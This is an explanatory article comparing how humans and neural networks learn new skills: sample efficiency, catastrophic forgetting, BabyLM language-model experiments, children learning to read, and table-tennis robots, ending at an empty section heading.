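# Sample efficiency and sequential skill learning in humans and machine learning systems

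## Sample efficiency, sequential learning and joint training

A person may learn to read at six, to play tennis at ten and to drive at seventeen. Each skill takes little practice by the standards of machine learning, and learning to drive doesn't make the person forget how to read. Engineers who want one computer system to have several skills usually collect examples of all the tasks beforehand, mix them and train the system on the mixture, often with far more examples than any person would see. If they instead train the system on one task after another, it tends to lose the earlier skills.

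*Sample efficiency* is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Continual learning* means learning new things over a long period while keeping, and building on, what the learner already knew. People seem to do well at both and machines badly, but how badly depends a good deal on what counts as practice.

### How a neural network learns

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a picture of a letter, into an output, such as the letter's name, by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. The connections have adjustable strengths, called *weights* or *parameters*, which store what the network has learned. The weights start out random, and so do the answers. For each example, the training program measures how far the network's answer is from the right one (the error), works out whether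 raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this, one example at a time, for thousands or billions of rounds. The method for working out the corrections is called backpropagation, which *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes as a series of small adjustments.

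*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why networks learn slowly. The first is that the adjustments have to be small, because large ones would overwrite the effects of earlier examples and leave the network worse at handling new ones. The second is that networks start with weak assumptions. A learner's *prior* is what it assumes about a task before seeing any data from it, whether inborn or learned earlier. A generic network can fit almost any pattern, so it needs many examples to rule out the wrong ones. A learner that considers only a few possibilities learns faster, provided the right one is among them.

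Training often comes in stages. *Pretraining*, the first and largest, gives a model broad knowledge before any particular task. In this stage, a language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose. In *in-context learning*, the model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its input. Its weights do not change, so it does not retain what it learned once that text is gone. In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries actions and adjusts its weights to make rewarded ones more likely, without being shown example answers.

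### One task at a time, or all together

In *joint training*, engineers train one system on many tasks at once, with the examples mixed together. The definition in *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) requires all the data for all the tasks to be available throughout training, which is never the case for a schoolchild. In *sequential learning*, the tasks come one after another, and the learner cannot go back to the data from earlier ones.

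*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) compared these arrangements on three simulated reinforcement learning tasks. The researchers trained a separate network for each task, a single network on all three simultaneously, and a single network on one task at a time in a repeating cycle. In the repeating cycle, performance on a task began to decay as soon as training switched to another, and the results were far worse than with separate or simultaneous training.

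This sharp loss of an earlier task is called *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because the tasks share one set of weights, not because the network lacks room for both. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a network that forgets when it learns two tasks one after the other can learn both when their examples alternate. By contrast, people can learn several tasks in succession with little interference and do worse when the tasks are mixed, according to *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022).

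Training a network on new data alone makes it forget some of what it learned before, and continuing on old and new data together often gives poor results too. Practitioners therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, as van de Ven and colleagues describe, which makes it expensive to keep a network up to date. Language models go through several rounds of pretraining and later adjustment, as Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) note in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their training is therefore joint within a round and sequential between rounds.

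Engineers can reduce this forgetting with *replay*, in which the network revisits stored or regenerated past experience while it learns something new. In the 2018 experiments, replay made sequential training almost as effective as simultaneous training. Whether replay solves the problem depends partly on how sequential learning is defined. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) treats an external store of old examples as a workaround, because the network no longer has to retain the old task by itself. Under the strict definition above, a learner with such a store is not learning sequentially.

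### The level and the starting point

Botvinick and colleagues define sample efficiency as the amount of data a learning system needs to reach any chosen target level of performance. The choice of target matters. In an invented example, learner A can answer half the questions on a test before any practice, and learner B can answer a tenth.

| Score to reach | Examples A needs (starts at 50%) | Examples B needs (starts at 10%) | B ÷ A | B ÷ A, counting B's examples only from 50% |
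|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1,000 | no ratio | no ratio |
| 60% | 10 | 1,500 | 150 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 3,000 | 30 | 20 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 4 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

At a performance threshold of 60 per cent, A is 150 times as efficient as B. At 90 per cent A is five times as efficient, and at 95 per cent B is slightly ahead. A statement such as "people need a thousand times less data" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated level of performance, and a comparison at a beginner's level can give a very different result from one at an expert's level.

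The last column leaves out the first 1,000 examples to correct for B's late start, which lowers the ratio at 60 per cent from 150 to 50. This correction is rough because two learners with the same score may know different things. A may have reached 50 per cent by learning things that will help it later, while B may have memorised the easy questions.

### How much data, and how much damage

How much data a skill takes to learn is a separate question from whether learning it damages earlier skills, though discussions of human and machine learning often conflate the two. If an engineer gives every task its own network, training on tennis cannot harm reading, and nothing is forgotten. But reading cannot help with anything else either, and each network has to learn from its own data alone. Van de Ven and colleagues treat this arrangement as the naive solution that a real continual learner ought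 to beat. A student who crams vocabulary in one evening and has lost it after studying chemistry the next evening shows the opposite pattern, learning quickly but forgetting what was learned.

Lin and colleagues' experiment with a fairly small language model of 1.3 billion weights separates the two questions quite cleanly. They taught it 1,000 facts in sequence, then gave it a different question-answering test. With ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the score on that test fell by 89 per cent. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71 per cent. With their own method, which changes only the slots in a large memory table that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely, it fell by 11 per cent. The models gained about the same amount of new knowledge in each case. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the memory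 table makes the third model's design different from that of the other two. But careless fine-tuning of the memory model also caused catastrophic forgetting, so the design alone does not explain the result.

A system can also learn faster but forget more. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, report on five systems from a research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. One team tested two versions of a system that learned to classify successive sets of household objects. The programme's efficiency measure combines the speed of learning with the final level of performance, so it is not quite sample efficiency as defined above. On this measure, where 1 means no better than a network that learns a single task, the first version scored 3.40 and the second 1.61. On the retention measure, where zero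 means no loss, the first scored −20.81 and the second −0.44. The first version's retention also varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 15.22), and the team chose to develop the second.

Faster learning does not always mean more forgetting. The small steps that protect old learning do slow down new learning, and researchers call this tension the dilemma between stability and plasticity. But when Baker and colleagues weakened their system's protection of old knowledge to a tenth of the normal strength in a driving simulator, they report that efficiency fell by about half while retention, if anything, improved (the improvement narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold of statistical significance). The likely reason is that the system had been preserving tasks it had only half learned.

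Sample efficiency and sequential learning are also connected by *transfer*, the helpful or harmful effect of learning one task on learning or performing another. A pianist usually finds the violin easier to learn than a complete beginner does. This is forward transfer, and it appears as better sample efficiency on the second instrument. If learning the violin then improved the pianist's piano playing, that would be backward transfer. Catastrophic forgetting is an extreme case of negative backward transfer. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) proposes a benchmark for AI agents and lists sample efficiency, forward transfer and backward transfer as separate measures.

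### What counts as data

Comparing the sample efficiency of people and machines requires deciding which experience to count for each, and that decision can change the result by a factor of thousands. For most human skills, the largest source of experience is life before practice begins. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) puts learning to drive at about 20 hours of practice. Including the sixteen years before the first lesson, at sixteen waking hours a day, raises the total to about 93,000 hours. Patel thinks machines are far less sample-efficient than people on either count. Pretraining is a network's closest equivalent to those early years, so a consistent comparison would include both or exclude both.

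In an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow that Botvinick and colleagues describe, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. They had six tries with each pair before a new pair appeared. After many pairs, they needed only one try to learn which object to pick. It is hard to say how many examples a monkey needed to solve the last pair, because the count could be just that one try or could also include all the earlier pairs.

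Evolution is even harder to count, because there is no obvious way to convert generations of ancestors into training examples. Infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid. Lake and colleagues call such early abilities "start-up software" and argue that they speed up later learning whether they are inborn or learned in infancy. Their origin does matter when counting data, because it determines whether to attribute them to evolution or to the person's earlier experience. Engineers also build prior knowledge into machines. For example, the convolutional network, a standard design for recognising images, has a built-in assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Counts of training data do not normally include the years of research behind that design.

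BabyLM, a yearly competition in training language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, has changed how it counts repeated passes over the same data. In the first round, repeated passes generally did not count as more text (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) introduced a limit that does count repetition, and Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) keep it in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. In the larger of the two English tracks, a model may have a collection of 100 million words and read 1 billion words in all, so it can go through the full 100 million words ten times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article read ten times, which is still one article but uses up ten thousand words of exposure.

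Gul and colleagues justify the limit partly as fairer to groups with little computing power and partly because children do not hear the same input hundreds of times. They grant that a child might keep learning from the memory of a sentence after hearing it. Paraphrases also make it hard to count how much data a learner receives. Lin and colleagues presented each of 1,000 facts in a batch of 64 paraphrases, which could be counted as 1,000 items of data or 64,000.

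Some systems learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next, and practise on the experience it generates. A program that plays 100 real games and 10,000 simulated ones has used either 100 games or 10,100, depending on the purpose of the count. The smaller number is the useful one if real games are slow or dangerous. A comparison with a person should also account for how much the person rehearses mentally, which nobody records. The BabyLM organisers count the text a model generates during training towards its data limit, but they do not limit computation, partly because they doubt that the competing models use more than a child's brain does.

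## Learning to read, and the language that reading rests on

People have been writing for only a few thousand years, and for most of that time few could read. That is too little time for evolution to have prepared the brain for reading, as it may have for speech or recognising faces. Children therefore learn to read using general learning abilities and brain tissue that developed for other purposes. This makes reading a useful test of how much practice a new skill takes and whether learning it damages older ones.

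### From letters to words

In an alphabetic script, a child first learns which letters stand for which sounds. The child then learns to decode, which means sounding out the letters of an unfamiliar word and blending the sounds. With practice, the child recognises common words at a glance and sounds out only the rare ones.

Children can make early progress on the first two steps quickly. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, randomly assigned children aged about five to one of two 30-hour summer courses. Each ran for two weeks, with two teachers for every six children. One course taught letters, sounds and blending. The other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening comprehension, without using text. Afterwards, the children from the letters course could name more letters and sounds than before, and could read aloud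 more made-up three-letter strings, which they could not have memorised. The language group improved at neither. The letters group also got better at capitals, although their course had concentrated on lower case.

Learning to read fluently takes much longer than learning the links between letters and sounds. *The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) followed ten French children from the summer before they started school, when none could read more than seven words a minute. They read 33 words a minute on average after one school year and 59 after two. By the end of the first year all ten had mastered most of the letter-sound links, but their reading speeds ranged from 16 to 54 words a minute. The two best predictors of a child's reading speed were knowledge of those links and how quickly the child could name pictures.

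Recognising words at a glance seems to depend on a different kind of learning from sounding them out. *Learning and retrieving holistic and componential visual-verbal associations in reading* reports a four-year study of children. As their reading improved, a region on the underside of the left hemisphere became more sensitive to written words. This sensitivity correlated with how accurately they named familiar words on sight, but not with how well they read invented ones.

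Adults can learn to read too. Scientific American's *For the Illiterate Adult, Learning to Read Produces Enormous Brain Changes* describes women in northern India who spent six months learning to read and write Hindi and reached about a first-grade level.

None of these figures includes the learners' earlier experience of spoken language. A six-year-old who sounds out *c*, *a*, *t* recognises the result because the spoken word is familiar, and by that age the child may have heard tens of millions of words. Reading lessons teach the child to connect print to a language they already largely know. A language model has to learn the language itself from text, though it doesn't have to learn the shapes of letters because it receives the text as numbered tokens (units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word). The 30 hours of the summer course and the trillions of tokens of pretraining are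 therefore not directly comparable, because they were spent on different learning tasks.

### Does reading displace older abilities?

In literate adults, a small patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere responds to written words. This *visual word form area* lies in nearly the same place whatever script a person reads, among patches that respond most strongly to faces, objects, bodies or places. It cannot have evolved for reading, so its consistent location needs another explanation.

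The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's *neuronal recycling* hypothesis holds that reading takes over circuits whose existing properties happen to suit it. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues list three such properties: connections to the language areas, sensitivity to the points where lines meet, and high resolution at the centre of gaze. If reading takes over cortex that served another purpose, the older function may suffer, which would be a mild human counterpart of catastrophic forgetting.

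In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) looked for such a loss by scanning 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten were illiterate, 31 had learned to read at school as children, and 22 were "ex-illiterates" who had never attended school but had learned to read as adults. The third group allowed the researchers to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. The participants looked at letter strings, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recorded their brain activity through changes in blood flow.

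Better readers responded more strongly to letters in the word area, even among people who had never been to school. There was also some sign that words compete with faces for this area. Illiterate adults responded more strongly to faces there than literate adults of similar social background did. Across all 63 people, however, the link between better reading and a weaker face response was only marginally significant (p = 0.09, when the usual threshold is 0.05).

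The researchers then found the spot near the word area where each person responded most strongly to faces. Responses at that spot and immediately around it did not vary with reading skill, but further out, better readers responded less to faces. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that the competition was modest and that it limited the spread of face responses into neighbouring cortex without weakening their centre. Reading may therefore take up cortex that face responses would otherwise have spread into, which is different from causing the loss of an ability already learned.

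A comparison between groups of adults cannot show what changed within any one person, and the groups differed in more than literacy. Some responses to faces and houses, for example, differed between people who lived in towns and people who lived in the countryside. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues avoided this problem by scanning the same ten children six or seven times each, about every two months through the first school year and, for eight of them, once more a year later. In the scanner, the children looked at pictures of words, numbers, faces, bodies, houses and objects, and pressed a button whenever the cartoon character Waldo appeared.

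Before school started, the researchers found no area that preferred words. About four months into the school year, they could detect one in the group as a whole. The areas for faces, houses, bodies and tools did not shrink or move. The earlier scans showed that before the children could read, the future word area had responded more to tools than to faces. It continued to respond to tools after it came to prefer words, though less strongly than to words.

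The researchers therefore revised the hypothesis. They suggest that responses to new categories develop in cortex that is not yet strongly committed, without displacing established responses. One of their tests does not fit this well, because the spots that later preferred words had been no less specialised beforehand than the spots around them. With only ten children, the study could also have missed small losses elsewhere. But it did test an older ability directly, which fMRI measurements alone cannot do. The children's memory for faces improved over the two years, and this improvement was associated with time at school but not with reading speed.

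A larger fMRI study in India, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), had similar results. It scanned people who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Learning to read had no harmful effect on the location or size of the areas for faces, houses and tools, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*. Patterns of activity for letters and for faces were more alike in readers than in non-readers, particularly in the left hemisphere. Falk Huettig, one of the researchers, says the word area is overlaid on its neighbours and still responds to other kinds of picture. So the same tissue seems to serve several purposes, and sharing it does not by itself cause a loss.

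Yeatman and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the four that randomly assigned people to learn reading, so only it can show what reading lessons cause. They measured the children's brain activity before and after the courses with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. If words displaced faces, children whose response to words grew should have responded less to faces. In the letters group, the two responses instead tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.48). But the course lasted only two weeks, and the word area did not yet prefer words by the end. Yeatman and colleagues also cite a study that followed children through elementary school, in which areas for limbs lost territory to areas for words, so some competition may take years to appear.

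None of these four studies shows that readers become worse at recognising faces or objects. The clearest candidate for a habit that reading disrupts is people's initial tendency to treat mirror images as the same thing, which makes sense for a cup whose handle can point either way but not for *b* and *d*. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, an editorial on a collection of such studies, suggests that reading may affect only the visual properties that conflict with it. It also describes a large study of children in which learning to read had no measurable effect on general tests of visual skill.

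There is thus fairly good evidence that people learn to read without much damage to their existing visual abilities. This is weaker evidence that the brain could withstand strictly sequential learning, in which older skills get no practice while the learner acquires a new one. A child learning to read still sees faces and hears speech every day, so the older skills stay in practice. That is closer to joint training, in which a network probably would not forget much either.

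### How many words a person hears

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children receive at most roughly a million words a month from the people around them, and as few as about 100,000 in homes with little talk. By his estimate, someone who reads two or three books a week receives roughly ten million more words a year. The table compares his estimates with the training data of several language models.

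| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 6 million to 60 million words |
| Adult of 20, from speech | 30 million to 200 million words |
| Adult of 20 who reads a great deal | up to about 400 million words |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 500 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 1 trillion tokens |
| Recent open models | about 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens |

From these figures, Frank estimated in 2023 that the gap was up to five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) for children and at least three for the most literate adults. The largest training set he mentions, known from a leak, had 3.6 trillion tokens.

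A common round figure for a child's language exposure is 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. Frank's monthly rates give between 14 million and 144 million by the age of 12, so the round figure fits a child in a fairly talkative household. Dividing 15 trillion and 40 trillion tokens by 100 million words gives ratios of 150,000 and 400,000. These are slightly too high because tokens are shorter than words. At the usual rule of thumb of four tokens to three words, the ratios are about 110,000 and 300,000.

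Dwarkesh Patel gives a larger estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, about 200 million words by adulthood. He assumes that a person hears and sees 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 210 million over eighteen years of sixteen waking hours a day. At that rate a person takes in about 960,000 words a month, so Patel's average is close to Frank's upper limit.

Patel then estimates that frontier models train on somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference "close to a million fold". Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the person's 200 million, and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens, so his phrase fits only the top of his range, and 50,000 to 500,000 better describes the rest. The correction for tokens would lower the ratio by another quarter. The uncertainty about people could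 raise it, since a child at Frank's lower limit hears about a tenth as much and still learns to talk.

Even the smallest of these ratios is very large, but they compare how much each learner received, not how much each needed to reach the same level. Much of a large language model's data went into breadth that no twelve-year-old has, such as the ability to answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages. The ratios therefore don't show how much data a model needs to match a child at something specific, such as English grammar.

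Frank offers three compatible explanations for the remaining gap. Evolution may have given infants some initial knowledge, or a brain whose structure makes certain things easy to learn. Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to, so their total sensory input far exceeds the word count. And much of what they hear comes in conversation, from adults who simplify their speech and respond to what the child says. Frank adds that part of the apparent gap may come from the tests, because researchers tend to give language models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help.

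### Language models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM competition can test some of these explanations because it limits models to roughly as many words as a child encounters. Under the original rules, set out in *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023), two tracks supplied fixed collections of 10 million and 100 million words, and a third limited only the amount of text. Later rounds let entrants in the two main tracks choose their own texts within the same word limits. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the competition serves both engineers who want ways to train on less data and child language researchers who want models whose experience is close enough to a child's that experiments on them might tell us something about people.

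The 100 million words the organisers provide in 2026 only partly resemble what a child hears. Gul and colleagues list about 28 million words of speech to children, 25 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is recorded conversation between adults.

In many of the tests, the model receives two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and passes if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical one. Guessing would be right half the time. Other tests allow some fine-tuning on the task, which gives the model training beyond the original data limit.

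The first round, in 2023, drew more than 30 entries. The best outperformed leading large language models on tests of grammar, language understanding and generalisation, although those models had been trained on thousands of times more text. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's. So most of the several-hundred-thousand-fold gap disappears for English grammar, at least as these tests measure it.

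The changes that helped were mostly engineering. One was to the training exercise. A *masked* model fills in words that the training program has hidden, using the text on both sides of the gap, rather than predicting the next word. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, combines the two exercises, as do some other strong entries of recent years. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked model that changed its pattern of hidden words during training. A plausible reason for these models' success is that hiding different words on each pass turns one sentence into several problems, so the model learns more from the same text.

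Gul and colleagues report that more computation was also associated with better scores in the 2024 round, and the first round had already shown gains from more passes over the text. Some of the early success therefore depended on repeated training on the same text, which the competition now limits.

Ordering the material from easy to hard, known as *curriculum learning*, helped much less. The idea is attractive because parents and schools both start with simple language. Several teams tried versions of it in 2023, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* lists one entry that sorted the sentences by difficulty before training a small version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In general, such methods worked less well than changes to the model or the training exercise. One possible reason is that a network that goes through the whole collection many times soon reaches the hard sentences whatever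 the order. Another is that sorting makes training more like sequential learning, in which networks tend to lose the early material. Order may still matter for children, who usually hear a sentence once and can ignore what they don't understand.

The BabyLM challenge has also tested two of Frank's explanations, sensory experience and conversation. For the 2024 round, the organisers released a dataset that paired text with images (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024), and in 2025 they added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with another model, as a child does with a parent. Gul and colleagues report that no entry that used images beat the organisers' baseline models, and no interactive entry beat the best text-only models. The organisers have since merged both tracks into the main ones, partly because too few teams entered.

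*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) trained a model on dialogue and then used reinforcement learning to reward good replies. The best version scored 56 per cent on the main grammar test, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. But it did better than the baseline at keeping track of what happens to objects in a story, scoring 36 against 28.

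These results count against the simplest versions of Frank's explanations, in which adding pictures or a conversation partner to an ordinary language model would close the gap. They provide little evidence about versions that require richer experience and interaction. A captioned photograph is a poor substitute for picking up a cup while someone talks about it, and a score from another model is a poor substitute for a parent who wants to know what the child means. Interactive entries even had an advantage, because the 2026 rules count the text a teacher model produces towards the limit, but not the teacher's own training data.

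The competition has recently moved beyond English. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) attracted 18 teams, and its two best systems overall read text in both directions, as masked models do. The third-best was a standard left-to-right model, so reading in both directions was not a decisive advantage. The main 2026 competition adds a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a combined 100 million words. Its workshop is at the end of October 2026, so the main competition's latest results are from 2025.

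Models trained on human-sized data still lack an important ability, learning a new task in context. Frank observed in 2023 that a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game, while models trained on a similar amount showed no in-context learning and produced incoherent text. Three years later, Gul and colleagues still describe in-context learning as hard to instil in models of this size. The gap between children and models thus depends heavily on the skill. A model can learn to judge which of two sentences is grammatical from 100 million words, but nobody has yet shown that this is enough for it to pick up a new task from a description.

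### Learning from one child's recordings

A collection of stories and subtitles doesn't show what a child was looking at when someone spoke. Recordings of real children would, but Frank notes that the main archive of conversations with children is too small to train a large language model, and that collections with video are smaller still. He describes one workaround, which is to have a large model write simple stories to train a small one. The resulting small models are surprisingly competent, but the large model learned to write those stories from its own training data, so the small model's word count omits most of the data that went into producing them.

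In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech. The recordings came from a camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to associate words with the images that appeared alongside them. It could then match many everyday words to the right objects, including some pictures of a kind it had not seen in training.

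At twelve waking hours a day, 61 hours is about five days of a toddler's life. So a network without built-in knowledge of objects or people can learn the meanings of some common nouns from very little data, provided it receives the words together with images of the things they name. People had already transcribed the speech into separate written words, which is help that a child does not get. The network also learned only to match words with pictures, whereas many children of 25 months are beginning to combine words into sentences of their own.

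## Learning ball games

A player has only a fraction of a second to hit a moving ball, whereas a beginning reader can take as long as necessary over a word. The learner has to predict where the ball will go, time a movement to meet it, and correct that movement while making it. Table tennis robots went from amateur level to beating professionals in less than two years, so the amount of practice people and machines needed can be compared at more than one level of skill.

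### What it takes to return a ball

A table-tennis ball can travel faster than 20 metres a second, and often takes less than a quarter of a second to get from one player's racket to the other's. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures in describing a robot built by Sony. Elite players need about 230 milliseconds to respond to what they see, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). At 20 metres a second, a ball would travel 4.6 metres in that time, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of the table.

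A player who waited to see where the fastest shots were going would therefore miss them. Good players start moving earlier, using the opponent's swing and the first part of the ball's flight to predict the rest. Most shots give players more time. In one set of matches that Mukai and colleagues cite, top players hit the ball an average of 0.66 seconds after their opponents.

Spin makes the prediction harder because it bends the ball's path and changes how it bounces. The stroke must also be very accurate. Mukai and colleagues calculate that on a long shot, an angle error of less than a fifth of a degree moves the landing point by 10 centimetres.

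The same delay affects corrections. By the time a player notices that the racket is off course, it is already somewhere else. Players must therefore also learn how their arms will respond to the brain's commands, so that most of the stroke is right from the start.

### From beginner to expert

People usually improve quickly when they take up a sport and more slowly later. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) reports some rough figures from the recruitment of opponents for a robot at Google DeepMind. A professional coach played 59 volunteers and sorted them by skill without seeing their answers to a questionnaire about their experience.

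The beginners had typically played for less than a year and less than once a month, or fewer than a dozen sessions. Intermediate players had mostly played for more than a year, at least weekly, with little or no coaching. Advanced players all had more than three years' experience and some coaching. The players Sony calls elite had played for over ten years and trained an average of 20 hours a week, according to Nature Asia. Ten years at that rate is about 10,400 hours, though they probably trained less as children.

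If a beginner's dozen sessions lasted two hours each, the elite player has had more than 400 times as much practice. People therefore learn to play a recognisable game of table tennis quickly, but take much longer to learn to play it well. These figures show how long people at each level had played, not exactly how long it takes to reach that level. Some of the beginners would never become advanced players however long they continued, and people who improve slowly may be more likely to give up.

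Experienced players can still improve quickly at something specific, as an experiment on baseball batting shows.

### Mixing strokes or practising them in blocks

Someone learning several strokes can practise each in a block or mix them up. Blocked practice feels more productive, and players tend to perform better during it, but mixed practice led to better results later in a laboratory experiment reported in *Contextual Interference Effects on the Acquisition, Retention, and Transfer of a Motor Skill* (Shea and Morgan, 1979). People learned three movement tasks in blocks or in random order, then took a test ten minutes or ten days later. Psychologists call the advantage of mixed practice the *contextual interference effect*.

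Hall, Domingues and Cavazos (1994), in *Contextual Interference Effects with Skilled Baseball Players*, tried this with 30 members of a Californian college team, who had played competitively for an average of 9.5 years. They had to hit fastballs, curveballs (which bend in flight) and change-ups (slower pitches meant to upset the batter's timing). The researchers ranked the players by batting skill, divided the ranking into groups of three, and randomly assigned one player from each group to each condition.

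All the players continued their normal training. Two of the groups also had two extra sessions a week for six weeks, with 15 pitches of each type per session, or 540 pitches in all. One group received each session's pitches in random order and the other in three blocks of 15. The table gives the average number of solid hits out of 45, as judged by two coaches.

| Stage | Mixed practice | Practice in blocks | No extra practice |
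|---|---|---|---|
| Test before training (pitches mixed) | 12.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Fifth extra session | 16.7 | 17.9 | – |
| Eighth extra session | 19.8 | 21.8 | – |
| Test after training (pitches mixed) | 19.9 | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| Test after training (pitches in blocks) | 25.3 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

The block group was slightly ahead during practice, but not by a statistically significant margin. On the mixed test afterwards, the mixed group had improved by 57 per cent, the block group by 25 per cent and the others by about 6 per cent. Hall and colleagues attribute this to batters having to identify the pitch before choosing a swing in a game. Mixed practice trains both steps, whereas a batter in the middle of a block already knows which pitch is coming. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed group also did better when the test pitches came in blocks.

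With ten players in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain. The score also leaves out how often players made contact with the ball, which is an important part of batting. The researchers counted a pitch only if the batter made contact, and threw it again later if he missed or did not swing.

Laboratory studies have found the contextual interference effect quite consistently. Some studies of real sports have found strong benefits and others have not, and few have tested highly skilled players. The baseball result is therefore among the more favourable findings from sport.

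Mixing tasks also helps neural networks, but mainly because it stops them from losing one task while they learn another. The batters who practised in blocks didn't lose any skill, but they improved less. Flesch and colleagues found that people do worse when tasks are mixed, which seems to contradict the baseball result. The results may differ because the batters already knew how to hit all three pitches. Another possible reason is that each block lasted only 15 pitches and every session included all three types, so even the block group never went long without practising each one.

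### Training a robot on simulated balls

Robots have played table tennis since 1983. In 2024, D'Ambrosio and colleagues described the first robot to play full competitive matches at a human amateur's level, an industrial arm mounted on rails. It learned its strokes in a *simulator*, a program that calculates how the ball and the arm would move. Simulated practice is fast and can't break anything, but a skill that works in the simulator may fail on the real robot because the program never matches the world exactly.

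The researchers first recorded 480 shots from a ball-throwing machine and 40 minutes of play between people. They worked out each ball's starting position, speed and spin from the camera images, which gave them about 2,600 realistic shots to reproduce in the simulator.

They then trained two small neural networks, one for forehand returns and one for backhand returns. In each simulated exercise, the network faced one incoming ball and received a reward if its return landed on the other side of the table. The training method tried many small variations of the weights and shifted the weights towards the variations that earned more reward. The researchers then trained copies of these networks further for narrower skills, such as aiming left, hitting fast or returning a serve with underspin (backward spin). The finished robot had 17 of these skills, each in its own network.

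A separate controller chose a skill each time the opponent hit the ball. It first picked forehand or backhand. In a rally, it then looked up how well each skill had handled similar balls and used five hand-written rules to draw up a shortlist. One rule favoured shots to the opponent's weaker side. The controller also updated a score for each skill after every shot, so it gradually stopped using skills that failed against a particular opponent.

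The controller had little time to decide. If it chose at the moment of the opponent's hit, it could not estimate the ball's speed accurately. Waiting three time steps left too little time to reach fast balls, so the researchers had it wait one time step.

Finally, the robot played against people. The researchers added the balls it faced to the collection and retrained the networks. They repeated this seven times for rallies and twice for serves over three months, with more than 50 opponents. Balls that the robot had missed could appear more often in the next round of training. The final collection contained about 17,600 shots.

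In the evaluation, the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat all the beginners and 55 per cent of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. The robot could not serve, so the human always served, but the rules helped the robot somewhat by not letting the human win a point directly from the serve. When five people played under rules that allowed such points, the robot won only one match.

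The opponents also learned during the matches. The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, but by the second, some of the better players had noticed that it could not handle underspin. A game lasts only about 20 points, so they learned this from very little data. The robot adapted too, and its results improved again in the third game, but it could only change how often it used its existing skills. Learning to return more underspin would have required another round of training.

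### Simulated practice in years

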